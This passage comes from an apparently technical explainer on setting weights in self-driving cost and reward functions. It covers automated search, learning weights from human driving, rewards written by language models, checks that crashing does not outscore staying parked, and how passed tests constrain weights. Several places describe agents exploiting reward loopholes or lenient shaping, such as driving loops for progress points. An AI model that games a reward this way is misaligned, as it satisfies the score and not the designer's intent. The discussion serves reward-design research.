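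*Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Global Optimization* (2016) applies this method to LQR weights. The software picks weights, computes the controller from an approximate model of the machine, runs an experiment and measures the cost. The measured cost has its own weights, which stay fixed during the search. Because the model is imperfect, using those fixed weights in the LQR design may not give the best controller for the real machine. Searching over LQR weights, rather than directly over the controller's settings, avoids controllers that would be unstable even on the model.

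**Evolutionary search** keeps a population of weight settings. It runs and scores them all, discards the worst, and makes new settings by combining and randomly changing the best. A population of 20 over 50 generations takes 1,000 evaluations, so the method is practical mainly when runs take little time or many can happen at once. *LQR based improved discrete PID controller design* uses a genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary search, to set three state weights and one input weight. It scores each setting with a separate measure of how the machine responds over time.

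All three methods need a score to rank behaviours, so the designer still has to decide how much overshoot to accept for more speed. A score can be easier to write than a cost function because it only grades finished runs and the optimiser doesn't have to plan with it. But the search can choose weights that worsen anything the score leaves out.

### Fitting the weights to human driving

Designers can also infer the weights from recorded human driving, as Abbeel and Ng proposed. In an early example, Stanford researchers used an algorithm to infer the trade-offs for a robotic car in a parking lot from a few demonstrations of good trajectories. They argued that giving such demonstrations is often much easier than balancing the terms by hand.

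Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving with Style*, apply the idea to a Volkswagen planner that generates many possible trajectories in each planning cycle. Their method treats the driver as approximately optimal, using the same exponential formula as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. It then looks for the weights that make the recorded human driving most likely:

1. Record a human drive, together with what the car's sensors perceived.
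2. Replay the recording, and let the planner generate its trajectories at each moment.
3. Find the generated trajectories that lie closest to what the human did.
4. Using the current weights, compute the average of each feature over all generated trajectories, with more probable trajectories counting more.
5. If that average is higher than the human's value, raise the feature's weight. If it is lower, reduce the weight.
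6. Repeat until the averages match.

The two-scenario example shows the effect of step 5. With a = 1, the assumed driver passes the pedestrian fast 92% of the time, so its average closeness is 0.96. A human who passes slowly has a closeness of 0.5, so the method raises a. With a = 60, the assumed driver passes the parked car only 12% of the time. Its average closeness there is 0.02, compared with 0.2 for a human who passes, so the method lowers a. If the weight on delay stays at 1, fitting both scenarios together gives a ≈ 20. A human with a weight of 10 or 40 would normally have made the same choices, so this result depends on the assumption about how often drivers pick worse options. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that many reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour.

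They report that the fitted weights outperformed expert-tuned weights on several measures and in real-world tests. However, they recorded the data in static environments and switched off object recognition and the prediction of other road users' intentions. The result therefore concerns basic features such as lane position, and does not show that the method could learn to deal with traffic.

As Knox and colleagues pointed out, fitting usually starts from features people have already chosen. In the Volkswagen planner, people also wrote the constraints that a trajectory must satisfy before the car may drive it, and fitting does not change them. People must also decide which drivers to record and whether to copy their habits. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) add that such methods need large, high-quality datasets and that the learned rewards often generalise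 poorly.

A single set of fitted weights may not suit every situation. In a follow-up, *Driving Style Encoder* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019), the Volkswagen group trained a neural network to predict new weights for each upcoming planning cycle. The predicted weights did better than a small collection of fixed weight sets, and about as well as weights chosen with advance knowledge of the situation. Rosbach's doctoral thesis on this work, *A Hybrid Approach to Automated Driving* (2024), describes a later version that is also meant to keep the driving consistent as the weights change between cycles.

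### Language models that write rewards for a racing game

Language models can now carry out several steps of the tuning loop. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used them to write reward functions for Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. They gave the language model the goal of winning races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. They compared the results with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent whose reward function experts had refined over time.

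The search ran for four rounds. In each round:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote ten reward functions, each a weighted sum of simpler terms such as progress and collision penalties. It chose the weights as well as the terms.
2. A filter kept the five functions that agreed best with earlier judgements of which driving was better.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trained one agent on each of these five functions.
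4. GPT-4.1, a related model that can process video, compared the agents in pairs, and the system picked the overall winner.
5. One of the researchers watched the winner and wrote comments, which went into GPT-4o's instructions for the next round.

From the second round on, GPT-4o could change a weight or rewrite, remove or add a term. Its instructions were to limit the changes, because too many at once can have unexpected results. Human designers have the same reason to change one thing at a time.

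Ma and colleagues repeated the whole search ten times and compared it with two simpler versions. They tested the final agents on one track with one car, and each agent started last against 19 computer-controlled opponents. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Version | Valid agents | Better average placing than GT Sophy |
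|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward function per round | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Language-model comments instead of human ones | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The researcher's comments clearly mattered, since without them most agents spent too much time in collisions or off the track. The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 earlier judgements to do comfortably better than chance and each round produced only ten. GPT-4.1 was a reasonable substitute for a human judge, since it agreed with human experts on 74% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 79%.

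The search takes a lot of computing time. Fully training a GT Sophy agent takes about ten days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Ma and colleagues shortened training to a fifth of that during the search, but twenty shortened runs still take about 40 days on the same equipment. An evolutionary search with 1,000 full training runs would take 27 years on it.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether better weights could fix a poor reward function. Nearly all the functions that GPT-4o wrote, including the bad ones, contained terms that could closely reproduce the best function's rewards with the right weights. They took two functions that had produced poor agents and adjusted only the weights until the rewards on a set of recorded laps correlated almost perfectly with the best function's. They then trained new agents.

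For one function, this was enough to improve performance. With the other, the new agent finished in better positions but had more collisions than the researchers would have expected from the best function, possibly because collisions take up little of a typical lap. Two functions can agree almost everywhere on the recorded laps and still treat collisions differently, and an agent that trains for days can learn to exploit the difference.

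Peng and colleagues use a similar approach for urban driving in a simulator. Models that process both images and text write the reward terms and choose which traffic situations the agent should practise at each stage. People can still help choose the features by adding to the quantities that the reward may use.

### Tuning a driving controller by conversation

*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) describes a system that lets passengers adjust a car's cost function with requests in everyday language. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, changes the target speed and six weights, which cover speed tracking, acceleration, steering rate, steering angle, lane position and collision risk. The controller samples many possible sequences of steering and acceleration, predicts where each would take the car, and averages the sequences,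 with low-cost ones counting most.

Trajectories whose estimated collision probability exceeds a threshold also receive a very large fixed penalty, which the language model cannot change. New weights take effect only after the passenger reads a plain description of the change and approves it.

The language model gives each weight an integer from 1 to 10. The software converts it as follows:

weight = hand-tuned value × integer / average of the six integers

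Experts chose the hand-tuned values for smooth and safe driving, so the language model adjusts an existing design rather than creating one. Because the integers are divided by their average, raising some of them lowers the weights whose integers stay the same. When a passenger said "I'm feeling dizzy", the model raised the integers for smooth driving to 6 and 7 and left the one for collision risk at 5. The average rose to 5.83, so the adjustable weight on collision risk fell from its hand-tuned value of 100 to about 86. The passenger would not see this change, because the description leaves out the weights.

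Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tested eight requests in a simulated lane merge. The table shows four of them.

| Request | Speed / acceleration / steering-rate integers | Average speed (m/s) | Average acceleration (m/s²) | Average steering rate (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling dizzy | 5 / 7 / 7 | 3.33 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Feeling better, drive normally | 7 / 5 / 5 | 3.50 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Be conservative | 4 / 6 / 6 | 3.14 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
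| Very late, be quick | 9 / 2 / 3 | 3.52 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

The integers changed in sensible directions, and the car was slower after the cautious requests. The evidence on comfort is weaker than the researchers suggest. They write that comfort-oriented requests lower acceleration and steering rates, but the car accelerated and steered slightly more for the dizzy passenger than for the one who had recovered. "Be conservative" produced as much acceleration as "be quick". The differences are small, and the paper gives one figure per request without showing how much repeated runs vary. Traffic also limited what the car could do, so every merge took between 10.0 and 10.4 seconds.

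In a second experiment, the car was on a ramp and first had to yield to a vehicle that would not make room, then speed up. With weights based on an instruction to put safety first, the car yielded but was slow to regain speed. With weights based on a description of a clear road after the merge, it collided during the merge.

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues say the collision happened because the clear-road weights did not prioritise collision risk. By their formula, however, the adjustable weight on collision risk was exactly 100, the same as its hand-tuned value. The speed weight had risen from 2.2 to about 3.1, and the acceleration weight had fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. Collision risk had therefore lost importance only relative to speed, and the large fixed penalty did not prevent the crash. When the researchers used the safety-first weights for the yielding phase and the clear-road weights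 afterwards, the car yielded and then accelerated as they wanted. Switching weights requires a person or a perception system to recognise when the yielding phase ends.

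## Checking a function by arithmetic before running it

An engineer can find some mistakes in a cost function before running it by describing two or three possible drives, adding up what each would score, and checking whether people would rank them in the same order. This is one of eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues applied to published reward functions for self-driving cars. In a reward function, a higher score is better.

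| Check | What the designer does | If the function fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Look for terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome | Flaw |
| 2. Preference order | Score two drives that people would clearly rank | Flaw |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Calculate the crash rate that the function accepts | Flaw |
| 4. Loopholes | Score a bad habit the agent has learned against the same drive without it | Flaw |
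| 5. Missing terms | List the outcomes that matter and look for any that no term measures | Flaw |
| 6. Redundant terms | Look for an outcome that two terms both measure | Warning |
| 7. Trial and error | Ask whether anyone tuned the function to make an agent perform better | Warning |
| 8. Incomplete description | Write out the function, the step length, the discount factor and what ends a drive | Warning |

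Doing the eighth check first makes sense because the calculations depend on its result. A penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to 60 points a minute if a step lasts 0.1 seconds, but 15 if it lasts 0.4. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one gave all of these details. They got the missing details by writing to the researchers.

The seventh check would flag most of the tuning described so far. All eight groups that explained their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error. Later experiments confirmed that this can fit a reward to one learning algorithm. Knox and colleagues accept a change prompted by an agent's behaviour if the change corrects how the function measures outcomes or affects only a separate shaping term.

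### Missing, redundant and shaping terms

A function cannot penalise what it does not measure. If it rewards progress and has no term for passenger comfort, the car can brake and accelerate hard without penalty. Knox and colleagues compared ten published functions with a list of eight concerns, including fuel, wear, traffic law and passenger experience. They judged that every function left out at least one, though they call this judgement highly subjective.

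Redundant terms count the same outcome twice. Suppose a reward in dollars subtracts 20,000 for a collision, including 5,000 for repairs to the car, and a separate term subtracts all repair costs. The function then subtracts 25,000 for a collision that should count as 20,000. The designer can't simply delete either term, because the collision term also covers injuries and the repair term also covers ordinary wear. The designer has to take the 5,000 for repairs out of the collision term instead.

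A shaping term rewards behaviour that the designer thinks will help, usually to speed up learning. For example, a reward might give 1 point for each kilometre of progress and subtract 100 for a collision, and a designer who dislikes weaving might add a penalty of 1 for each lane change. This works well on a quiet motorway. But suppose a driver in the next lane starts to drift towards the car, and changing lanes would cut the chance of a collision from 1.2% to 0.4%. That reduction is worth about 0.8 points and the lane-change penalty is 1, so the car stays in its lane.

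A fuel term could also discourage an evasive manoeuvre, but fuel is a real cost, and a sensibly weighted fuel term would rarely outweigh the penalty for a collision. A lane change usually does no harm in itself, so avoiding one doesn't justify accepting more danger.

Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed, including rewards for overtaking and for steering straight. In one racing game, a reward for staying near the middle of the track kept the cars off the fastest line. They studied eight of the 13 papers closely, and none of the eight stated the shaping terms separately from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

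There are ways to add hints without changing which behaviour is best. The best known is potential-based shaping, which gives each state a number Φ and adds this to the reward at every step:

γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

When the discount factor γ is below 1, later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 1 and Φ is −1 times the remaining distance in kilometres. Driving a kilometre closer to the destination earns 1 point and driving a kilometre away loses 1, so a car that drives in a circle gains nothing. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox cautions that people often overlook the method's assumptions.

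A cruder hint would give 1 point for each kilometre driven towards the destination and subtract nothing for driving away. This creates a loophole that the fourth check can expose. On a 10-kilometre trip, a direct drive earns 10 points, but a car that first drives 20 laps of a block, with one kilometre of each lap towards the destination, earns 30.

### A crash against a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues tested whether published functions give a higher score to staying parked than to crashing halfway through a trip, as any sensible function should. The table gives their estimates for five of these functions, with one correction.

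| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Town driving along a planned path | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| Roundabout | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Turning at an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −120 | −2,342 | −31.4 |

(For the crash in the crowd, the paper prints −515.71. The reward formula gives about −2,342, which also fits the risk figure that the paper goes on to calculate.)

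The first three functions score the crash higher than staying parked. The CARLA function gives 1 point per metre, so half of a one-kilometre trip earns 500 points. As Knox and colleagues reconstruct it, the collision term subtracts at most 0.00002 points, equivalent to 0.02 millimetres of progress. Fully leaving the lane subtracts 2 points.

Seven of the nine testable functions scored the crash higher. All nine scored arriving highest, so a car that could drive perfectly would still get its best score by arriving safely. The wrong order matters when the car cannot reliably arrive, which is normal for an agent in training.

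The result depends on which papers Knox and colleagues chose. Their 19 papers included all the work on reinforcement learning for driving that they had found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected driving venues. They arbitrarily picked ten of these for close study, then set one aside because collisions seemed impossible in its task. Seven of the remaining nine functions failed, but one of those was for the racing game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it. Without it, six of eight functions failed. They also had to assume some trip lengths and speeds, but the margins in the table are so wide that modest changes would not reverse the order.

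The ten papers date from 2017 to 2020, so the result does not measure current practice. Hand-weighted rewards are still in use, however. The 2026 survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes some rewards built from collisions, progress and smoothness, and others made of hand-designed weighted components.

Designers should compare the scores for crashing and staying parked on the longest trip the car will make. If the function gives 1 point per kilometre and −100 for a collision, a crash halfway through a 10-kilometre trip scores 5 − 100 = −95, which is below the 0 for staying parked. A crash halfway through a 300-kilometre trip scores 150 − 100 = 50, so the function fails because crashing scores higher than staying parked.

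### How many crashes the function accepts

A function that passes the second check can still accept far too many crashes. The third check calculates its indifference point p, the chance of arriving at which setting out scores the same as staying parked. For the 10-kilometre trip, staying parked scores 0, arriving scores 10 and the crash scores −95:

0 = 10p − 95(1 − p)

So 105p = 95, and p is about 0.905. The function favours driving even if nearly one trip in ten ends in a crash.

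Distance per collision is easier to compare with human driving. At this p, the car completes 0.905 / 0.095 = 9.5 trips, or 95 kilometres, for each crash. It also drives 5 kilometres on the trip that ends in the crash, so driving scores the same as staying parked at one collision per 100 kilometres. That figure is the collision penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. The trip length cancels out, as long as staying parked scores zero and the function has no other terms.

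Only two of the nine published functions have an indifference point of this kind, since the other seven score the crash above staying parked.

| Task | Assumed trip | p | Accepted distance per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning at an intersection | 20 m | 0.835 | 0.11 km |
| Driving through a crowd | 40 m | 0.962 | 1.02 km |

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported collisions in the United States. They multiplied the collision risk of 16- and 17-year-olds, who crash most often per kilometre, by 37 to represent drunk drivers of that age. Under the crowd-driving function, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as these drivers would be acceptable. That ratio implies that a drunk teenager has a collision roughly every 2,000 kilometres. For the intersection function to require the same distance per collision, its collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to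 about 180,000.

The intersection function's weights make a turn worthwhile even when the chance of a crash is about one in six, a risk no reasonable driver would take. Comparing by distance is slightly too strict for a function written for one intersection, because 20 metres of turning across traffic is riskier than 20 metres of average road.

The time limit also affects p. The intersection function subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds, so a car that waits out the 20-second limit loses 1 point. The same researchers used a 60-second limit when something blocked the view. Waiting out that limit loses 3 points, which lowers p to about 0.65 if the collision penalty and everything else stay the same. Attempts would then score as well as waiting even if about one in three ended in a crash.

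The learning algorithm may also change the rewards before it uses them. Knox gives the example of a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1,000,000 for a collision, which looks extremely cautious. Some algorithms clip large rewards, and if one clips every reward to between −1 and 1, the reward for a collision becomes −1. If staying parked scores 0, clipping lowers p, the chance of reaching the goal at which driving and staying parked score equally, from 0.999999 to 0.5.

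Discounting can also weaken the collision penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, a collision 23 seconds ahead counts for a tenth of its penalty. Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their calculations because they were judging the task as the researchers had specified it. An engineer who wants to predict what an agent will learn would need to repeat the calculations with discounting included.

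### When the right penalty is too heavy to learn from

The collision penalty would have to be small to keep an agent that still drives badly from learning to stay parked. If the agent earns 1 point per kilometre and crashes every 5 kilometres, it gains from driving only if the penalty is less than 5 points. Once it crashes only every 500 kilometres, the penalty can be almost 500 points.

Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty gradually by including the true penalty in the reward from the start and adding a separate, temporary shaping term that offsets part of it. If the true penalty is 2,000, the shaping term could offset 1,996 of it at first and then shrink to zero as the driving improves. After that, the agent learns from the true reward alone.

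Knox also recommends plotting the true and shaped returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the true one falls, the agent is exploiting the leniency. This is a sound way to organise the problem, but Knox and colleagues did not train an agent with it. They left showing that agents can learn from functions that pass the first three checks for future work.

### Comparing a function with human rankings

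The crash-versus-parked check uses one pair of drives. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend it to many pairs with the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, the reward function ranks the same set by return, and the coefficient measures how well the rankings agree. With no ties, it is:

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

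The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Ties change the denominator. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the result in tasks that never end, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same conditions.

The example gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A fourth option, a gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing, scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. The function ranks this gamble above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs of options. The coefficient is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total, which gives (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

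Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the number helps people choose between reward functions. They asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to pick the better of two for a small grid game in which an agent has to find food and water. The participants also saw a ranking of 12 trajectories.

| | Without the coefficient | With the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the function that trained better agents | 65% | 93% |
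| Reported workload (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 |

Without the coefficient, more than half of the participants did no better than chance. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the ranking came from the game's own performance measure, while real experts can be inconsistent or wrong. Producing a ranking also takes time, which the study did not count.

In a second experiment, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune eight weights themselves for Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Everyone could see how their weights scored pairs of recorded landings that an expert had judged. Six people also saw the coefficient, which updated after every change. Agents trained on those six people's final functions landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with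 20% for agents trained on the other five people's functions. The six who saw the coefficient also reported about 30% less workload.

The size of that improvement is very uncertain because the groups had only five and six participants (the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points). Participants who had the coefficient still did almost as much tuning, changing the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. The game's standard reward function produced successful landings every time, so even the assisted participants fell well short of what these features allow.

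The number of comparisons needed probably varies by task. In the grid game, coefficients from 12 trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200. The Gran Turismo filter that Ma and colleagues used relies on the same coefficient and needed about 100 judgements. A full ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairs, so the two tasks needed more similar amounts of comparison than the figures 12 and 100 suggest.

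### Trajectories that nobody compared

A coefficient of 1 shows agreement only on the trajectories that were ranked. In the four-option example, raising the crash penalty from 50 to 100 lowers the gamble's score to 9 − 10 = −1. All six pairs now agree, so the coefficient is 1. But the function still scores driving above staying parked whenever the chance of a crash is below one in eleven. Including a second gamble with a 5% chance of crashing would have exposed this, because it scores 4.5 even though most people would still rather stay parked.

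Muslimani and colleagues warn that checking a function only on trajectories from a narrow range of situations can miss errors that appear in other situations. They suggest collecting varied trajectories, for instance from agents partly trained on different reward functions. This makes the check broader, but someone still has to choose the situations in which those agents run.

Designers can easily overlook a pair of options that would expose a bad weight. In the example of the car behind the van, they would have to compare waiting 30 seconds with passing 20 centimetres from a pedestrian to find the fault in the clearance weight of 10. Designers who had seen only the wider street would have had little reason to list that pair. The optimiser compares whatever options are available, including ones the designers never ranked.

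## What a passed test says about the weights

When a car makes the choice its designers want in a test, its weights give that choice the lowest cost. Many other combinations of weights would have done the same. Passing the test therefore rules out some combinations but doesn't show which of the remaining ones will work in other scenarios.

### The inequalities behind a test

Write w for the list of weights and f for an option's list of feature values. The weighted sum that gives the option's cost is then w·f. The wanted option costs no more than a rejected alternative if

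w·(f(alternative) − f(wanted)) ≥ 0

The part in brackets, the difference vector, lists how much more of each feature the alternative has. A test gives one inequality for each rejected alternative, so a test with 15 options gives 14. Weights are compatible if they satisfy every inequality from every test, which means they would have produced the wanted behaviour in every tested scenario.

In the earlier example, the cost was T + a·P, with T for delay and P for closeness to people. Waiting behind the parked car instead of passing it gives the difference vector (10, −0.2), so 10 − 0.2a ≥ 0, or a ≤ 50. Passing the pedestrian fast instead of slowly gives (−3, 0.5), so −3 + 0.5a ≥ 0, or a ≥ 6. The compatible weights are therefore those from 6 to 50, the same range found earlier.

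At exactly 6 or 50, two options tie, and the optimiser may pick the wrong one. Setting every weight to zero also satisfies all the inequalities, but then every option has the same cost and the car could do anything. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) excludes these cases by requiring the wanted option to be strictly better. The paper is about testing whether a robot's reward function agrees with a person's.

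Now suppose the car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. It can squeeze past (T = 0, P = 1.5) or wait behind (T = 20, P = 0.2), and the designer wants it to wait.

| Weight a | Squeeze past | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 22 | Squeezes past |
| 30 | 45 | 26 | Waits |

Both weights passed every earlier test, and the results gave no reason to prefer 30 over 10. But the car's choice switches at a weight of 20/1.3, or about 15.4. A designer who stopped at 10, the first value that worked, now has a dangerous car, while one who happened to stop at 30 has a car that behaves well.

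If the designer adds the cyclist to the tests, only weights from 15.4 to 50 remain compatible. Amin, Jiang and Singh study a formal version of this process. An agent acts for a person in a series of tasks, and each time its choice surprises the person, the person demonstrates the right one. The aim is to keep surprises few. In simulation a surprise does little harm, but on the road it could be a collision.

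These inequalities apply to weighted sums. With a gated score, if every rejected option in a test hits somebody, any positive weights will pass, so we can't learn anything from the test about the relative weights of progress and comfort.

### When success carries over

In some new scenarios, every compatible weight makes the car do what the designer wants. Suppose another pedestrian stands closer to the road, so that passing fast has T = 0 and P = 1.4, and passing slowly has T = 3 and P = 0.6. The designer again wants the car to pass slowly. That requires a to be at least 3.75, which is true of every value from 6 to 50.

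| Scenario | Difference vector | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | (10, −0.2) | a at most 50 | Tested |
| Pedestrian at the kerb | (−3, 0.5) | a at least 6 | Tested |
| Pedestrian closer to the road | (−3, 0.8) | a at least 3.75 | Covered by the tests |
| Cyclist | (−20, 1.3) | a at least 15.4 | Not covered |

With one weight to set, a designer can compare the limits directly. The general rule works for any number of weights: every compatible weight setting makes the wanted choice exactly when the new difference vector is a non-negative combination of the tested ones. In other words, it must be possible to multiply each tested vector by zero or a positive number, add the results and get the new vector. For the second pedestrian, this works:

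0.205 · (10, −0.2) + 1.682 · (−3, 0.5) ≈ (−3, 0.8)

One half of the rule is easy to prove. An inequality stays true when both sides are multiplied by the same positive number, and true inequalities add up to a true inequality. So if the new vector is a sum of positive multiples of tested vectors, the same multiples of the tested inequalities add up to the new inequality, and all compatible weights satisfy it.

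The other half is Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities. According to the lecture notes in MIT's *Nonlinear Optimization* (2025), when a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some non-negative multipliers combine them into an obviously false statement, such as 0 ≤ −1. The lemma can be applied to the inequalities from the tests plus one that describes the wrong choice in the new scenario. If some weights satisfy all of them, those weights pass every test but fail in the new scenario. If no weights do, the multipliers exist and can be used to build the new difference vector from the tested ones.

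The only multipliers that produce the cyclist's vector are about −1.39 for the parked car and 2.05 for the pedestrian. Multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so the proof no longer works. The pedestrian test showed that the car will accept a delay of at least 6 seconds to reduce closeness by one unit, but waiting behind the cyclist would delay it by 15.4 seconds per unit.

The size of a difference vector has no effect on whether the tests cover it. A scenario with the vector (−30, 5) involves a longer delay and much more danger than either test, but its vector is ten times the first pedestrian's, so every compatible weight gives the correct choice. The cyclist scenario isn't covered, even though it looks milder.

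Standard software can find the multipliers by solving a linear program, which is quick even with thousands of inequalities. If the tests do not cover the new scenario, the software can return weights that pass every test but fail in that scenario. When a scenario has several alternatives, the designer has to check each one.

The same calculation finds redundant tests, whose inequalities follow from the others. Once the cyclist test is included, for example, the test with the pedestrian at the kerb puts no further limit on the weight. Brown and colleagues use linear programming to remove such tests. In a small grid game, where a robot should reach a goal on an island without entering the water, only two tests remained. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to wandering over more land, and the other checks that it prefers land to water.

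Brown and colleagues built tests for a driving simulation from 100 preferences given by a simulated person. One test used only six of those preferences and still classified every reward function in the evaluation correctly. A long list of passed tests may therefore limit the weights no more than a few well-chosen ones would. A pilot with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy.

### Features that the tests never varied

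Suppose the designer adds a term for driving on the pavement, so the cost becomes T + a·P + c·M, where M is the number of metres driven on it. In the parked-car and pedestrian tests, no option took the car onto the pavement, so M was always zero and c had no effect on the results. The car would pass with c set to 5, to 0, or even to a negative number, which would reward it for driving on the pavement.

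Then a lorry blocks the street. The car can mount the pavement (T = 2, M = 10) or wait (T = 60, M = 0). Nobody is nearby, so P is zero for both options, and the designer wants the car to wait.

| Pavement weight c | Mount the pavement | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 60 | Mounts the pavement |
| 5 | 52 | 60 | Mounts the pavement |
| 6 | 62 | 60 | Waits |

The car waits only if c is above 5.8, and no earlier test could have shown whether it is. In terms of (T, P, M), the new difference vector is (−58, 0, 10). Every tested vector has a zero in the last place, so no combination of them can produce the new one. More tests without a pavement option would not help.

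A test can put a lower bound on c even if the car never drives on the pavement, as long as doing so was possible and would have saved time. The bound depends on how much time, so two tests that give very different bounds could look almost the same on video. If mounting the pavement for 10 metres would save 2 seconds, staying on the road shows only that c is at least 0.2. If it would save 58 seconds, staying on the road shows that c is at least 5.8.

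Both of these tests set only a lower limit on the weight c. A weight of 1,000 would pass them, but it would also make the car wait an hour behind a fallen tree rather than drive along ten metres of empty pavement to get past. For the car to go around the tree, with a delay of 2 seconds instead of 3,600, c must be below about 360. Finding an upper limit requires a scenario in which the car should drive on the pavement.

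*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from outside driving. Alice is tuning an assistant that buys flights. She wants cheap ones, but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. In her test, the best choice is a nonstop flight for $7. With a weight only on price, the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stopover. She adds a weight of 5 for each stop, the assistant picks the $7 flight, and she considers the job done. Because the assistant has never wrongly picked an overnight flight, she forgets to penalise them, and it buys one the next time.

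Alice's test showed that the $7 flight was best, but not how she would rank the others. To learn more about that ranking, Mindermann and colleagues have her choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the second, so if the two flights are otherwise alike, avoiding the overnight leg must be worth at least $2 to her.

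Comparing two rejected options adds an inequality of the same form as before, with the better of the two in place of the wanted option. In simulations with computer-generated answers, Mindermann and colleagues found that asking a series of small questions led to better choices in new environments than asking once for the best function overall. The advantage appeared after as few as five questions.

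### Features that always moved together

A feature can vary in every test and still have a poorly determined weight. Suppose the cost is T + a·P + e·K, where K measures closeness to the kerb on the same scale as P. In both tests the people were standing at the kerb, so K equalled P for every option. The inequalities then require only that a + e lie between 6 and 50.

A designer could pass both tests with a = 2 and e = 18, or with a = 18 and e = 2. The sum is 20 either way, so every option in the tests has exactly the same cost under both settings. The settings differ as soon as the features separate:

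| Scenario | Option | Cost with a = 2, e = 18 | Cost with a = 18, e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the road, far from the kerb | Pass fast (T 0, P 1, K 0) | 2 | 18 |
| | Pass slowly (T 3, P 0.5, K 0) | 4 | 12 |
| Empty kerb | Pass fast (T 0, P 0, K 1) | 18 | 2 |
| | Pass slowly (T 3, P 0, K 0.5) | 12 | 4 |

The first setting makes the car rush past a person in the road and slow down for an empty kerb, and the second makes it do the opposite. The tested vectors all have equal second and third entries, so they can't add up to (−3, 0.5, 0), the vector for the person in the road.

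More tests of the same kind don't solve this problem. The designer needs at least one test with a person away from the kerb, or with a kerb and no person nearby. Tests recorded on ordinary streets may seldom include either, because people there usually stand where pedestrians are expected to.

### Features missing from the function

With the cyclist, some compatible weights led to the right choice. If the function lacks the relevant feature, none may. Suppose a power cable has fallen across the lane. Driving over it causes no delay, going around it takes 5 seconds, and nobody is near either path. The function T + a·P has no feature that responds to cables, so it assigns 0 to driving over and 5 to going around. Preferring to go around would require −5 ≥ 0, which is false for every value of a.

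The earlier test results imply that delay has a positive weight. When two options differ only in delay, the car will therefore take the faster one, which is the wrong choice here. Tuning the weights can't fix this without making the car fail a test it now passes.

A test can reveal a missing feature by adding an inequality that contradicts the others. In the earlier example of the parked bus that hid a crossing, the parked car required 10 − 0.2a ≥ 0, and creeping past the bus required −7 + 0.1a ≥ 0. Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives −4 ≥ 0, so no weight a satisfies both. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers, here 1 and 2, exist whenever a system of linear inequalities like this one has no solution. The designer therefore has to change the function or give up one of the requirements.

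Tests can also hide the gap. Suppose the designers test the cable with onlookers standing beside it, so driving over it has P = 0.5. Any weight above 10 then makes the car go around, and a weight of 20 passes all three tests. But the car is avoiding the onlookers, so it will drive over the cable when the street is empty.

Brown and colleagues call shared features the biggest assumption behind their tests. Their guarantee holds only if the robot and the person judge behaviour by the same features. They point to techniques that let a robot detect when its existing features cannot explain a person's answers and ask about the missing one. That helps if the answers conflict with the existing features, but not if an onlooker happens to stand next to every cable. (In their Lavaland experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include both two sensor readings that stop agreeing and a hazard for which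 the designer built no indicator.)

### What behaviour can reveal about a reward

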